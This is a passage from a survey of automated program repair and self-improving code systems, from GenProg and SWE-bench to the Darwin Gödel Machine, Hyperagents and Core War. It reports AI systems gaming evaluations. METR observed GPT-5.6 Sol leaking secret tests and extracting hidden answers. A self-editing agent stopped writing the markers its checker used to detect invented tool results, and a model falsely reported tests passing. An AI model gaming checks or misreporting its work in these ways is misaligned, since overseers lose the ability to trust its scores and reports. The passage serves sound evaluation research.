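GenProg's designers have never published a point-by-point answer, as far as the literature shows. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a 2025 retrospective by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, comes closest. It doesn't discuss the count of two, but it grants that tests are partial by nature and that a program can always satisfy them without doing what the full, unwritten specification would require. But software projects have tests, while most lack formal specifications.

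They value GenProg mainly as an "existence proof" that a machine can generate useful patches for real programs. They also think the later standard, that a patch must agree with the developer's fix, is probably too strict. One of their patches removed a faulty loop from OpenLDAP, a directory server, and as a side effect limited a certain kind of tag to 127 values. The program defines only 30, so nobody would notice the limit in practice.

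They also defend repairs that delete functionality. In an earlier experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server by disabling part of a text-replacement function. When they replayed thousands of past requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. If an attack is under way at night and no programmer is available, losing a rarely used function may be better than leaving the hole open.

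That seems right, but it depends on knowing that the function is rarely used and that the danger is serious, and the test suite contained neither fact. The designers also originally pictured a developer looking at each patch. A wrong patch can still point to the faulty line, and Qi and colleagues recommend Kali's deletions for this use.

None of this justifies the original figure of 55 repairs out of 105, which appears on the project's own page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*. Only 18 of those 55 repairs could fairly be described as having "passed the available tests".

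### A test suite is a sample

The number of tests matters less than it seems, because a test suite is always a sample of what its author wants. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the programs that a search can reach is correct, and another fraction $g$ passes the tests without being correct. If the search is blind, the chance that the first program it accepts is correct is

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Searching for longer makes the search more likely to find a program that passes, but it doesn't change this ratio. More tests make $g$ smaller but cannot make $c$ larger. When $c$ is zero, every program that passes is a loophole, and perfect tests would reject them all. This is roughly what happened in the reruns. In the published results, 5 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct, or about 4.5 per cent.

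A stronger search reaches more programs, including more incorrect ones that pass the tests. Kali found plausible patches for nine more defects than GenProg, but correct patches for only one more. With a weak search, the flaws in a test suite can go unnoticed for years because the search never reaches the programs that would expose them.

Strength can also raise $c$ if it comes from knowing what good programs look like. Prophet, another repair system, learned which patches were likely to be right from programmers' past corrections, not from the test suite. It tried those patches first and produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects.

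Researchers changed their methods accordingly. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that the field had mostly counted patches that passed the tests, and describes two later approaches. Some systems generate more tests to catch bad patches, and others train a model to predict from the code whether a patch is correct.

### Language models as the source of mutations

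A language model takes Prophet's idea much further, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human code. In an evolutionary system, its edits can replace the random ones. Google DeepMind announced the best-known example, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025.

The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then prompts a language model with some earlier programs and their scores to get a change that would improve the scores. It runs the result, stores it if it is good enough, and builds the next prompt partly from the stored programs. This is the loop Koza used, except that the mutations come from a language model, which can read what the program is for and suggest an edit that a programmer might make.

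One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard comparison, Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice, takes 49. This problem is close to ideal for the approach because it has an evaluator that few software projects can match. The score is the number of multiplications, and anyone can confirm the answer by algebra, so $g$ is practically zero.

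Describing a task in words also leaves gaps. Sobania and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for a function that computes the average of a list. It returned one that computes the arithmetic mean, as most people would expect. But the researchers point out that "average" can also refer to the geometric or harmonic mean, and that an ideal system would ask which one the user meant.

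### SWE-bench Verified and tests that reject good work

The tests that let GenProg's patches through were too weak. Tests can also be too strict, and this became a serious problem once language models began writing good patches.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from Python projects that AI companies used for about a year and a half to measure how well their models write software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. It must write a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if all of them pass. OpenAI released the collection in 2024 after expert programmers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the bad ones.

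In February 2026 the company advised everyone to stop using it. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent of them:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct program that used another name failed at once.
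- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description never mentioned. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a correction that had dealt with three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

The engineers chose the 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole collection. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 by fair means, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9.

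Some models did solve such problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its working notes, the model recalled that a later release of the software had introduced a parameter of that name. The problems and their solutions were public, and the training data of every model OpenAI examined included some of them.

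A model that has memorized the official answer can pass a test that rejects other correct answers. Here too the score rose for a reason unrelated to what the test was meant to measure, though nobody had to tamper with anything.

### How to count a model that cheats

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon.

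In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

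The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting range is more than five years of full-time work.

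Counting cheating as failure has a drawback too, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. The score then reflects the model's tendency to cheat as well as its ability. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

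GenProg came to delete the trusted answers through a random edit that happened to be rewarded. GPT-5.6 Sol did not depend on chance in this way, since METR observed it reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR also suspects that the cheating rate depends on the exact wording of the instructions, so a different prompt might have produced different figures.

METR found some reassurance in how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see. It would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

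## The Gödel machine and its successors: self-rewriting by proof or by benchmark

GenProg changes programs that people give it, but not its own code. EURISKO rewrote its own rules, and Lenat eventually put some of its code where those rules could not change it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that may rewrite any of its software, including the code that approves rewrites, as long as it first proves that the rewrite will serve its goal.

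He called it a Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. The machine remains theoretical, but since 2025 researchers have built several systems named after it that accept rewrites based on test scores instead of proofs.

### The condition for a rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, imagines a computer that runs once, for $T$ time steps. Its initial software splits computing time between a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it. The proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, including itself.

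The machine's purpose takes the form of a utility function $u$, which gives every situation a number. A typical one is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect from the present step to the end of its life. The machine's state $s$ is everything in its memory, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. Because the surroundings may be uncertain, $E_\mu$ averages the total reward over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities $\mu$.

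The proof searcher writes a candidate program called *switchprog*, which would carry out a rewrite. It then looks for a proof that

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)].$$

- $t_1$ is the moment at which the machine would switch. The formula names a moment slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time.
- *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs *switchprog*, and if it is 0, the machine carries on as before.
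- The sign $\oplus$ means that the state is the real one except for this bit, which has the value given.

The left side is therefore the expected utility of switching, and the right side is that of keeping the present software, which would continue searching for other rewrites. If the searcher finds a proof before $t_1$, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ and hands control to *switchprog*. That program may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

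### Comparing a rewrite with waiting for a better one

The right side of the condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point every ten steps. It finds a rewrite that takes 100 steps to install and deletes the proof searcher, after which the machine would earn one point every five steps. Switching would bring 900 / 5 = 180 points, compared with 100 without any rewrite.

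But if the machine keeps its present software, it also keeps searching. Suppose the searcher would need 200 more steps to find a program that earns a point every two steps. Waiting would then earn 20 + 400 = 420 points, so the first rewrite fails the condition even though it is better than the present software.

Schmidhuber proves from this that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes is "globally optimal", meaning that running it now gives a higher $u$ than waiting for the searcher to produce something else. Because $u$ counts reward until the end of the machine's life, a proof that a switch raises $u$ must account for every further rewrite the new software will make.

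This strengthens the guarantee but makes the proof hard, because in the example the proof would have to establish something about what an unfinished search will find. Schmidhuber replies that the machine has to prove only which side is larger, not how large either one is. He gives the case of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install. Such a rewrite is easier to justify because the new searcher can find what the old one would have found, only sooner.

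### A goal written in as axioms

A proof needs axioms, which the designer has to provide. These axioms describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the initial software, the resources that actions use, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. The software contains a description of itself but, like von Neumann's design, avoids an infinite regress.

The machine plays little part in choosing its goal, as Schmidhuber's own examples show. In one, it receives a network of points and has a fixed time to find a short round trip through all of them. Its reward, given at the end, is one divided by the length of the trip. In another, it must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, and the reward is one divided by the time taken. In a third, it controls a robot that looks for petrol and earns reward for as long as it keeps running. His overview *2006: Celebrating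 75 Years of AI* (2007) describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", so it could be anything, like the extra machine F in von Neumann's design.

A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. Most changes of goal would fail this test, because software that pursues a different goal will usually achieve less of the original one. A replacement might pass if it led to the same actions and was faster to compute.

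The proof protects the goal as written. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting" environments, where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to save time, and this is correct according to the utility function. A designer who had hoped for an ever more capable problem solver left that goal out of the utility function, much as a sorting specification that accepts the empty list for any input leaves out the requirement to keep the input's items.

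Collecting unearned credit would be harder in a Gödel machine than it was in EURISKO, where the rule H59 added its name to other rules' discoveries. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms assumes that the two bits of memory that carry the reward can change only through an input from outside. If the hardware works this way, the machine can't fake a reward by rewriting its software. Even *switchprog* can't overwrite memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. So the machine does have a fixed part, but that part is all hardware.

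### Why useful proofs are out of reach

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Some of these may be statements that a particular rewrite is useful, and the Gödel machine must ignore those rewrites even if it has unlimited time. Schmidhuber doesn't think this should worry anyone, because people can't do much with an improvement they can't prove useful either. His argument is hard to accept, because programmers often adopt changes that nobody has proved useful and keep the ones that work.

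A more practical obstacle is the time the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs small programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time equal to a probability fixed in advance. With $K$ kinds of instruction, one natural choice is to give a program of length $l$ the probability $K^{-l}$. If there are ten kinds of instruction, a program 20 instructions long gets one step in every $10^{20}$, so at a billion steps per second its first step comes after roughly 3,000 years.

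Schmidhuber can still prove that this search is as fast as any other up to a constant factor, which here is $10^{20}$. He himself criticises earlier theoretical designs for hiding constants far larger than $10^{1000}$. He argues that a Gödel machine, unlike those designs, may find a proof that lets it speed up its own searcher, and that it can reuse proof methods that have worked before. But it has to find the first useful proof with the original, slow searcher.

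The axioms are a further difficulty, because they must describe the machine's surroundings in enough detail for it to prove the value of a rewrite. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that uses a language model to write code. Nobody knows how to write axioms that capture whether more tools would help this program, since that depends on how the model was trained and what the task is, and a testing tool made for one set-up may confuse the program in another.

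*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, treats the Gödel machine as the field's theoretical ceiling. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, let a program modify itself and periodically undid modifications that had not led to faster reward. In *Gödel Machines* he calls the algorithm much weaker in theory, because it measures usefulness instead of proving it. The Gödel machine's successors went back to measuring usefulness.

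### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI built a system that rewrites a coding agent. A coding agent is a program that sends a language model a programming task, runs the commands the model replies with, and repeats this until the task is finished. They deliberately made the first agent basic. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, and the editing tool could change a file only by replacing all of it.

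Only the Python code around the language model changed: the tools, the instructions to the model and the order of work. The model itself was not retrained.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the basic one, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request for a new feature.
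3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

If all goes well, the parents get better at programming. The design's central assumption is that they will then produce better children, because editing an agent is a programming task.

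The choice of parent is partly random. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its test tasks and already has $n$ working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50 per cent. The second falls as an agent has more children. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solves 20 per cent and has no children gets 0.047, almost the same. The system therefore keeps returning to weak agents that it has hardly explored, and no agent's chance ever drops to zero unless its score is perfect.

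Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. Every child first gets ten tasks, mainly to check whether it still works. A child that passes this stage on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software problems that OpenAI later advised against using, gets 50 more. If it then solves over 40 per cent and ranks among the top two, it gets a further 140. The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains exercises in several programming languages. A child must solve 40 per cent of the first ten Polyglot tasks to try the other 50.

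### What eighty iterations achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

A programmer might have made many of the changes. One agent introduced an editing tool that replaces a given piece of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and many later improvements built on that agent. Other changes made the agent try a task several times and ask a language model to pick the best attempt. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

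Zhang and colleagues made two main comparison runs. In one, the first agent did all the editing, so improved agents never got to edit anything. In the other, there was no archive, and each new agent that could still edit code replaced the one before. They also tried always choosing the agent with the highest score as the parent. The Polyglot figures here are for the tasks used during the runs, on which the first agent scored 14.0 per cent:

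| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made a larger difference than self-improvement in the strict sense, where improved agents do the improving. Without the archive, Polyglot performance did not improve at all, and one bad edit could spoil everything that followed. The run without self-improvement still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so a frozen language model with two simple tools and a record of failures could make most of the progress.

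There is some direct evidence that the agents became better editors. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in each of the two main comparison runs. All three runs had the same number of iterations, but the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each comparison run cost about $10,000. Three repetitions on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with little variation, so the result there was not due to luck.

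It is less clear how far the improvements carry over. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5. But all 200 of the SWE-bench tasks come from three Python projects, about three quarters of them from Django. On Polyglot, with the same newer model, the evolved agent scored 36.8 per cent, barely more than the first agent's 35.6.

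On Polyglot, self-rewriting improved the agent about as much as a change of model did. The runs used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. When the team put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the first agent and changed nothing else, it solved 32.0 per cent, slightly more than the best agent that 80 iterations had produced for o3-mini.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment of 150 iterations, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal, which was to stop false reports of commands being run. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a long record of earlier work to read, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

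To detect false reports of tool use, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it ran a tool. If the same markers appeared in text the model wrote, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent worked on three tasks and could score up to 2 points, half for making no false reports and half for using a tool in every reply.

One agent reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had stopped writing the markers, which its instructions said to leave alone, and recorded tool use in another format. The evaluator could therefore no longer detect invented results, though the model could still produce them.

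A comment in the altered code describes the change as a move to a structured format, so the change may have been ordinary cleanup that happened to raise the score.

The team had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-editing, and reports that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough to stop the cheating because the evidence came from code that the agents could change. To prevent this, something outside the agent would have had to record which tools it used.

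A similar risk existed in the main runs. When o1 looked for improvements, it had access to the hidden tests for the task the parent had failed, so it could have suggested building the answers into the agent. The team read the records and modifications and found no sign of this.

### What the agents could not rewrite

The agents could edit their own tools and methods, but not the benchmark, the language model, or the rules for keeping agents in the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues explain that letting the rules evolve too might have taken exponentially more computing. But the rules are ordinary code, and the researchers see no reason in principle why an agent could not edit them later.

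The rules for choosing parents partly define the system's purpose. An agent that could rewrite them could favor its own descendants without solving any more tasks, which would be H59's trick on a larger scale. In discussing safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the opposite approach, in which a part of the system that cannot be modified, like EURISKO's protected code, evaluates the rest and can halt it.

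### Judging an agent by its descendants

A benchmark score measures how well an agent solves tasks today. The Gödel machine's condition is broader, since it covers everything that follows from a rewrite, including later rewrites. An agent may be good at tasks and bad at producing improved versions of itself.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology presented in 2025, is meant to measure this second ability. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 45 per cent of its tasks and its children solve about 40 per cent, while another solves 38 per cent and its children about 50 per cent. A system that rates agents by their descendants would rank the second agent higher, even though its own score is lower.

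Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine had dropped Schmidhuber's condition, and this theorem restores a link to it. In a real run, the system can only estimate the measure from the descendants it has produced and tested so far, and their scores still come from a benchmark that somebody chose.

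*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another collection of software problems. Starting from an agent that solved 60.0 per cent, the Darwin version reached 86.7 per cent and the Huxley version 88.3 per cent, a difference of one task. The Huxley version had a clearer advantage in speed, needing a little over a third of the Darwin version's time.

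They then asked whether the scores were necessary. Their own system, ELITE, starts each round by proposing several improvements and building each one into a separate copy of the same parent. A language model reads the resulting code and judges which changes complement each other, overlap, conflict or are unfinished. It then writes one new agent that combines the compatible changes. Fixed checks confirm that the new agent runs and keeps to the permitted scope, but no agent attempts a benchmark task until the process is over. ELITE reached 85.6 per cent in about a ninth of the Darwin version's time.

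This result is evidence against the view that benchmark scores produced most of the improvement. Without scores to guide the process, its purpose comes from the language model's training and instructions, which supply the only standard for a better coding agent. That standard seems to be enough for coding agents, about which people have written a great deal. Ren and colleagues claim this only for the setting they tested, and they still needed a benchmark afterwards to find out that the process had worked. Performance collapsed when they removed the fixed checks.

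### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine had one more fixed part, the step in which o1 reads a failure and proposes an improvement. People wrote the instructions for this step specifically for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the whole design also depends on the task being similar to self-modification. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could get better at it without getting better at editing its own code.

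A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in a single program. The task agent performs the tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code, so the procedure for making improvements can also improve. The archive and the rule for choosing parents are largely unchanged.

The team tested this on two tasks that have little to do with repairing software. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move. The table gives median scores from five runs of 100 iterations each, on test tasks that the agents had not met before:

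| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The score of zero in paper review understates the first agent's ability, because it failed only by not giving its answer in the required format. Part of the early progress was learning that format. Hyperagents reached about the same level as the version adapted by hand, with no statistically significant difference in either task, but did not need a person to adapt the procedure each time. On the full Polyglot benchmark they offered no advantage, scoring 26.7 per cent against the original system's 30.7.

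The best evidence that the procedure itself improved comes from a transfer test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The frozen meta agents made substantial progress in 50 iterations, while the original meta agent made almost none. Some of the features they had developed were general, such as memory that persists between iterations and a record of which changes had helped.

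The evaluators in these tasks still determined what counted as good. Paper reviews were scored against the conference's actual decisions, so an agent could do well by predicting reviewers' habits without judging the research. In the robot test, the goal was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump, while the version adapted by hand often got no further than making it stand tall. The researchers count jumping as the better solution, and by height it is, but someone who wanted the robot to stand up straight would call it a loophole.

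In its main experiments, the team kept the language models, the evaluation and the method for choosing parents fixed. It reports only preliminary attempts at letting the system improve that method. It also says that its results do not establish self-improvement that accelerates itself or continues without limit.

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, applied a similar pair of agents to designing optimisation methods, again using the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents. They list the evaluation procedure among the project's source files and describe all these files as editable. As the agent with the missing markers showed, the tests in such a design need some protection before anyone can trust its scores.

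### What the laboratories say about their own code

All of these systems changed the software around a frozen model. The companies that train the models also use them to write code, including code for developing later models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026.

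The figure comes from the company and measures the amount of code, so it is weak evidence of who decided what the code should do. By the same kind of count, compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades. Claude has more to decide than a compiler, because a request in ordinary English leaves far more open than a FORTRAN program does. But Claude could write a high percentage of the code while people chose every task.

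OpenAI addressed that question in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), writing that "people still set our research priorities". This too is a company's account of its own work. In it, the purpose comes from the people who set the system its task, as the utility function does in Schmidhuber's design.

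## Darwin and Core War: programs that fight for memory

In most of the systems described so far, someone had to state what made a program good, and the statement often left something out. In 1961 three programmers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey started a game that needed almost no such statement, because a program was good if it outlasted its rivals in the computer's memory.

People wrote the competing programs in Darwin and its descendant, Core War, so neither game was a self-programming system. But the games provided a way to evaluate programs, and by 2026 researchers had added a language model to generate them.

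### Darwin

V. A. Vyssotsky proposed Darwin one day in August 1961, and Douglas McIlroy programmed its umpire that night. They and Robert Morris, a colleague at Bell Laboratories, later described the game in a letter, *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971).

Each player wrote a program for the IBM 7090, and all copies of it formed a species. The umpire scattered the copies over a shared stretch of memory, usually 10,000 locations, and kept track of which species occupied what. A program could make three kinds of request:

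- **Probe** a location, to learn which species occupied it, if any, and how far the free space around it extended.
- **Kill** the occupant of a location it had probed.
- **Claim** free space it had probed, for a new copy of itself.

Each species could also have up to twenty protected locations. A program that probed one of these lost control of the computer, and the program it had probed ran instead. Searching for enemies was therefore necessary but risky. The game ended when only one species was left or time ran out.

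The programs ran directly on the machine, so the umpire couldn't stop one from breaking the rules. Instead, all the players got to see everyone's code after each game. The three players at Bell Laboratories found this just as satisfactory as simulating every instruction, and thought it made the game 20 or 30 times faster. It probably worked because people had written the programs and could be embarrassed if caught cheating, which Lenat couldn't rely on with the rules that EURISKO wrote.

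The smallest program that could search, kill and reproduce took about 30 instructions. McIlroy wrote a 15-instruction program that could probe and kill but not reproduce. Players could protect up to twenty locations, enough to make his whole program impossible to kill, so they lowered the limit. His program still won a few rounds while the other programs were bad at searching.

Morris ended the game a couple of weeks after it began, with a program of 44 instructions. When the program found the edge of a free space, where another program began, it probed a location a short distance further in, say three locations. If that location was protected, the program lost control and tried a different distance next time. If the probe succeeded, it killed the enemy and used the same distance on the next one.

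This worked because the rules gave all members of a species the same protected locations, so a number that was safe against one member was safe against all. New copies also started with a number that had already worked. The more an enemy species crowded the memory, the faster Morris's program destroyed that species.

Morris's program learned from the same kind of right-or-wrong signal as Friedberg's machine, but it had only one small number to learn, and Morris had written everything else.

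The players set several versions of Morris's program against each other, each with different protected locations, and found no single best species. When one species grew at the expense of a second, it became vulnerable to a third, and the populations rose and fell in turn.

### Core War and the one-instruction program

A. K. Dewdney popularized a similar game, Core War, in his *Scientific American* column in 1984. According to *Core War Frequently Asked Questions*, the first description of the game was a set of guidelines that he and D. G. Jones had written at the University of Western Ontario that March.

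Core War runs on a simulated computer, so players don't need to trust each other. The computer's memory, called the core, is a ring of cells, usually 8,000. Each cell holds one instruction in a simple language called Redcode. Code and data share the same space, and any program may overwrite any cell, including its own. The programs take turns, one instruction at a time. A program that executes a DAT instruction, which only stores data, stops running. The last program still running wins.

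The simplest Core War program is Imp, which consists of the instruction `MOV 0 1`. Redcode counts addresses from the instruction that uses them, so this means "copy what is in this cell into the next cell". If Imp starts in cell 100, its first three steps are:

| | Cell 100 | Cell 101 | Cell 102 | Cell 103 | Runs next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `MOV 0 1` | empty | empty | empty | 100 |
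| After step 1 | `MOV 0 1` | `MOV 0 1` | empty | empty | 101 |
| After step 2 | `MOV 0 1` | `MOV 0 1` | `MOV 0 1` | empty | 102 |
| After step 3 | `MOV 0 1` | `MOV 0 1` | `MOV 0 1` | `MOV 0 1` | 103 |

An empty cell contains a DAT, so Imp would stop at cell 101 if it hadn't just put a copy of itself there. It writes each instruction just before executing it. After 8,000 steps it is back in cell 100, and it can continue forever.

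Imp is good at surviving but seldom wins. *The beginners' guide to Redcode* explains that when Imp overwrites another program, that program also starts executing `MOV 0 1` and becomes a second Imp, so the game is a tie. The opponent counts as alive, even though none of its original code may be left, because the rules define survival only as still executing something.

### Bombing, replication and scanning

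Most successful programs use one or more of three strategies, which Corewar Docs' *Strategies* compares to rock, paper and scissors.

The classic bomber is Dewdney's Dwarf. It adds 4 to a stored address, copies a DAT to that address, and jumps back to the start, so each bomb lands four cells past the last. After 2,000 bombs and 6,000 instructions, Dwarf has hit every fourth cell in the core, including at least one cell of any program that occupies four consecutive cells and doesn't move. Dwarf itself survives because the core's size, 8,000 cells, is divisible by 4, so the last bomb lands on the cell where it already keeps its DAT.

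Replicators make so many copies that losing a few hardly matters. One of them, MICE, won the first international tournament against 30 other entries. Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* describes how it worked. MICE copied its eight instructions, starting with the last, to a place about 833 cells away. It then set the copy running and made another.

MICE depended on an instruction called SPL, which lets a program run in two places at once. Dewdney added SPL to the game in 1985, in *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, with a rule that limits its value. Each player still gets every other turn no matter how many copies are running, so each of 1,000 copies runs a thousandth as often as a single copy would.

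Every copy of MICE also checked whether its first cell had changed. If it had, an Imp had probably overwritten the cell and would soon have taken over the copy, so the copy executed a DAT to stop itself. The player lost little, because the remaining copies then got more turns.

A scanner reads cells at regular intervals and attacks wherever it finds something. Many scanners first drop SPL instructions on the target. These make the enemy start useless processes, which use up its turns until the scanner kills it.

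Scanners tend to beat replicators for this reason, and replicators tend to beat bombers because some copies survive the bombing. Bombers tend to beat scanners, partly because a scanner wastes time attacking the bombs as if they were enemy code. A program's chance of survival depends on which opponents it meets, and a change that helps it against one kind may hurt it against another.

### Fighters evolved by a language model

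In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to write Core War programs and propose changes to them. They ran the resulting programs and kept the better ones. The title refers to the idea in biology that a species must keep evolving just to hold its place among competitors that are also evolving.

They scored a program in a battle of $N$ programs and $T$ steps by

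$$\text{Fitness}_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T} \cdot \frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau},$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if program $i$ is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is not. At every step, the programs still running share the same small reward. If two programs both last the full 80,000 steps, each gets 1 point. If one stops the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. A program that merely stays alive can't get more than 1 point in such a duel unless its opponent stops, so the formula rewards killing as well as surviving.

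In the first experiment, the system tried to evolve a program against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 rounds of changes per opponent. Kumar and colleagues compared the results with programs that the model wrote without any evolution:

| Programs | Share of human programs |
|---|---|
| One program written without evolution, on average | defeated 1.7% |
| Best of eight written without evolution | together defeated 22.1% |
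| All evolved specialists | together defeated 89.1% |
| All evolved specialists | together defeated or tied with 96.3% (283 of 294) |
| One evolved specialist, on average | defeated or tied with 27.9% |

The 96.3 per cent figure counts a human program as matched if even one specialist in the collection beat or tied with it, so a player who had to enter a single program would care more about the 27.9 per cent. Most specialists had become good at fighting the opponent they had evolved against, much as GenProg's patches were good at passing the tests they were given.

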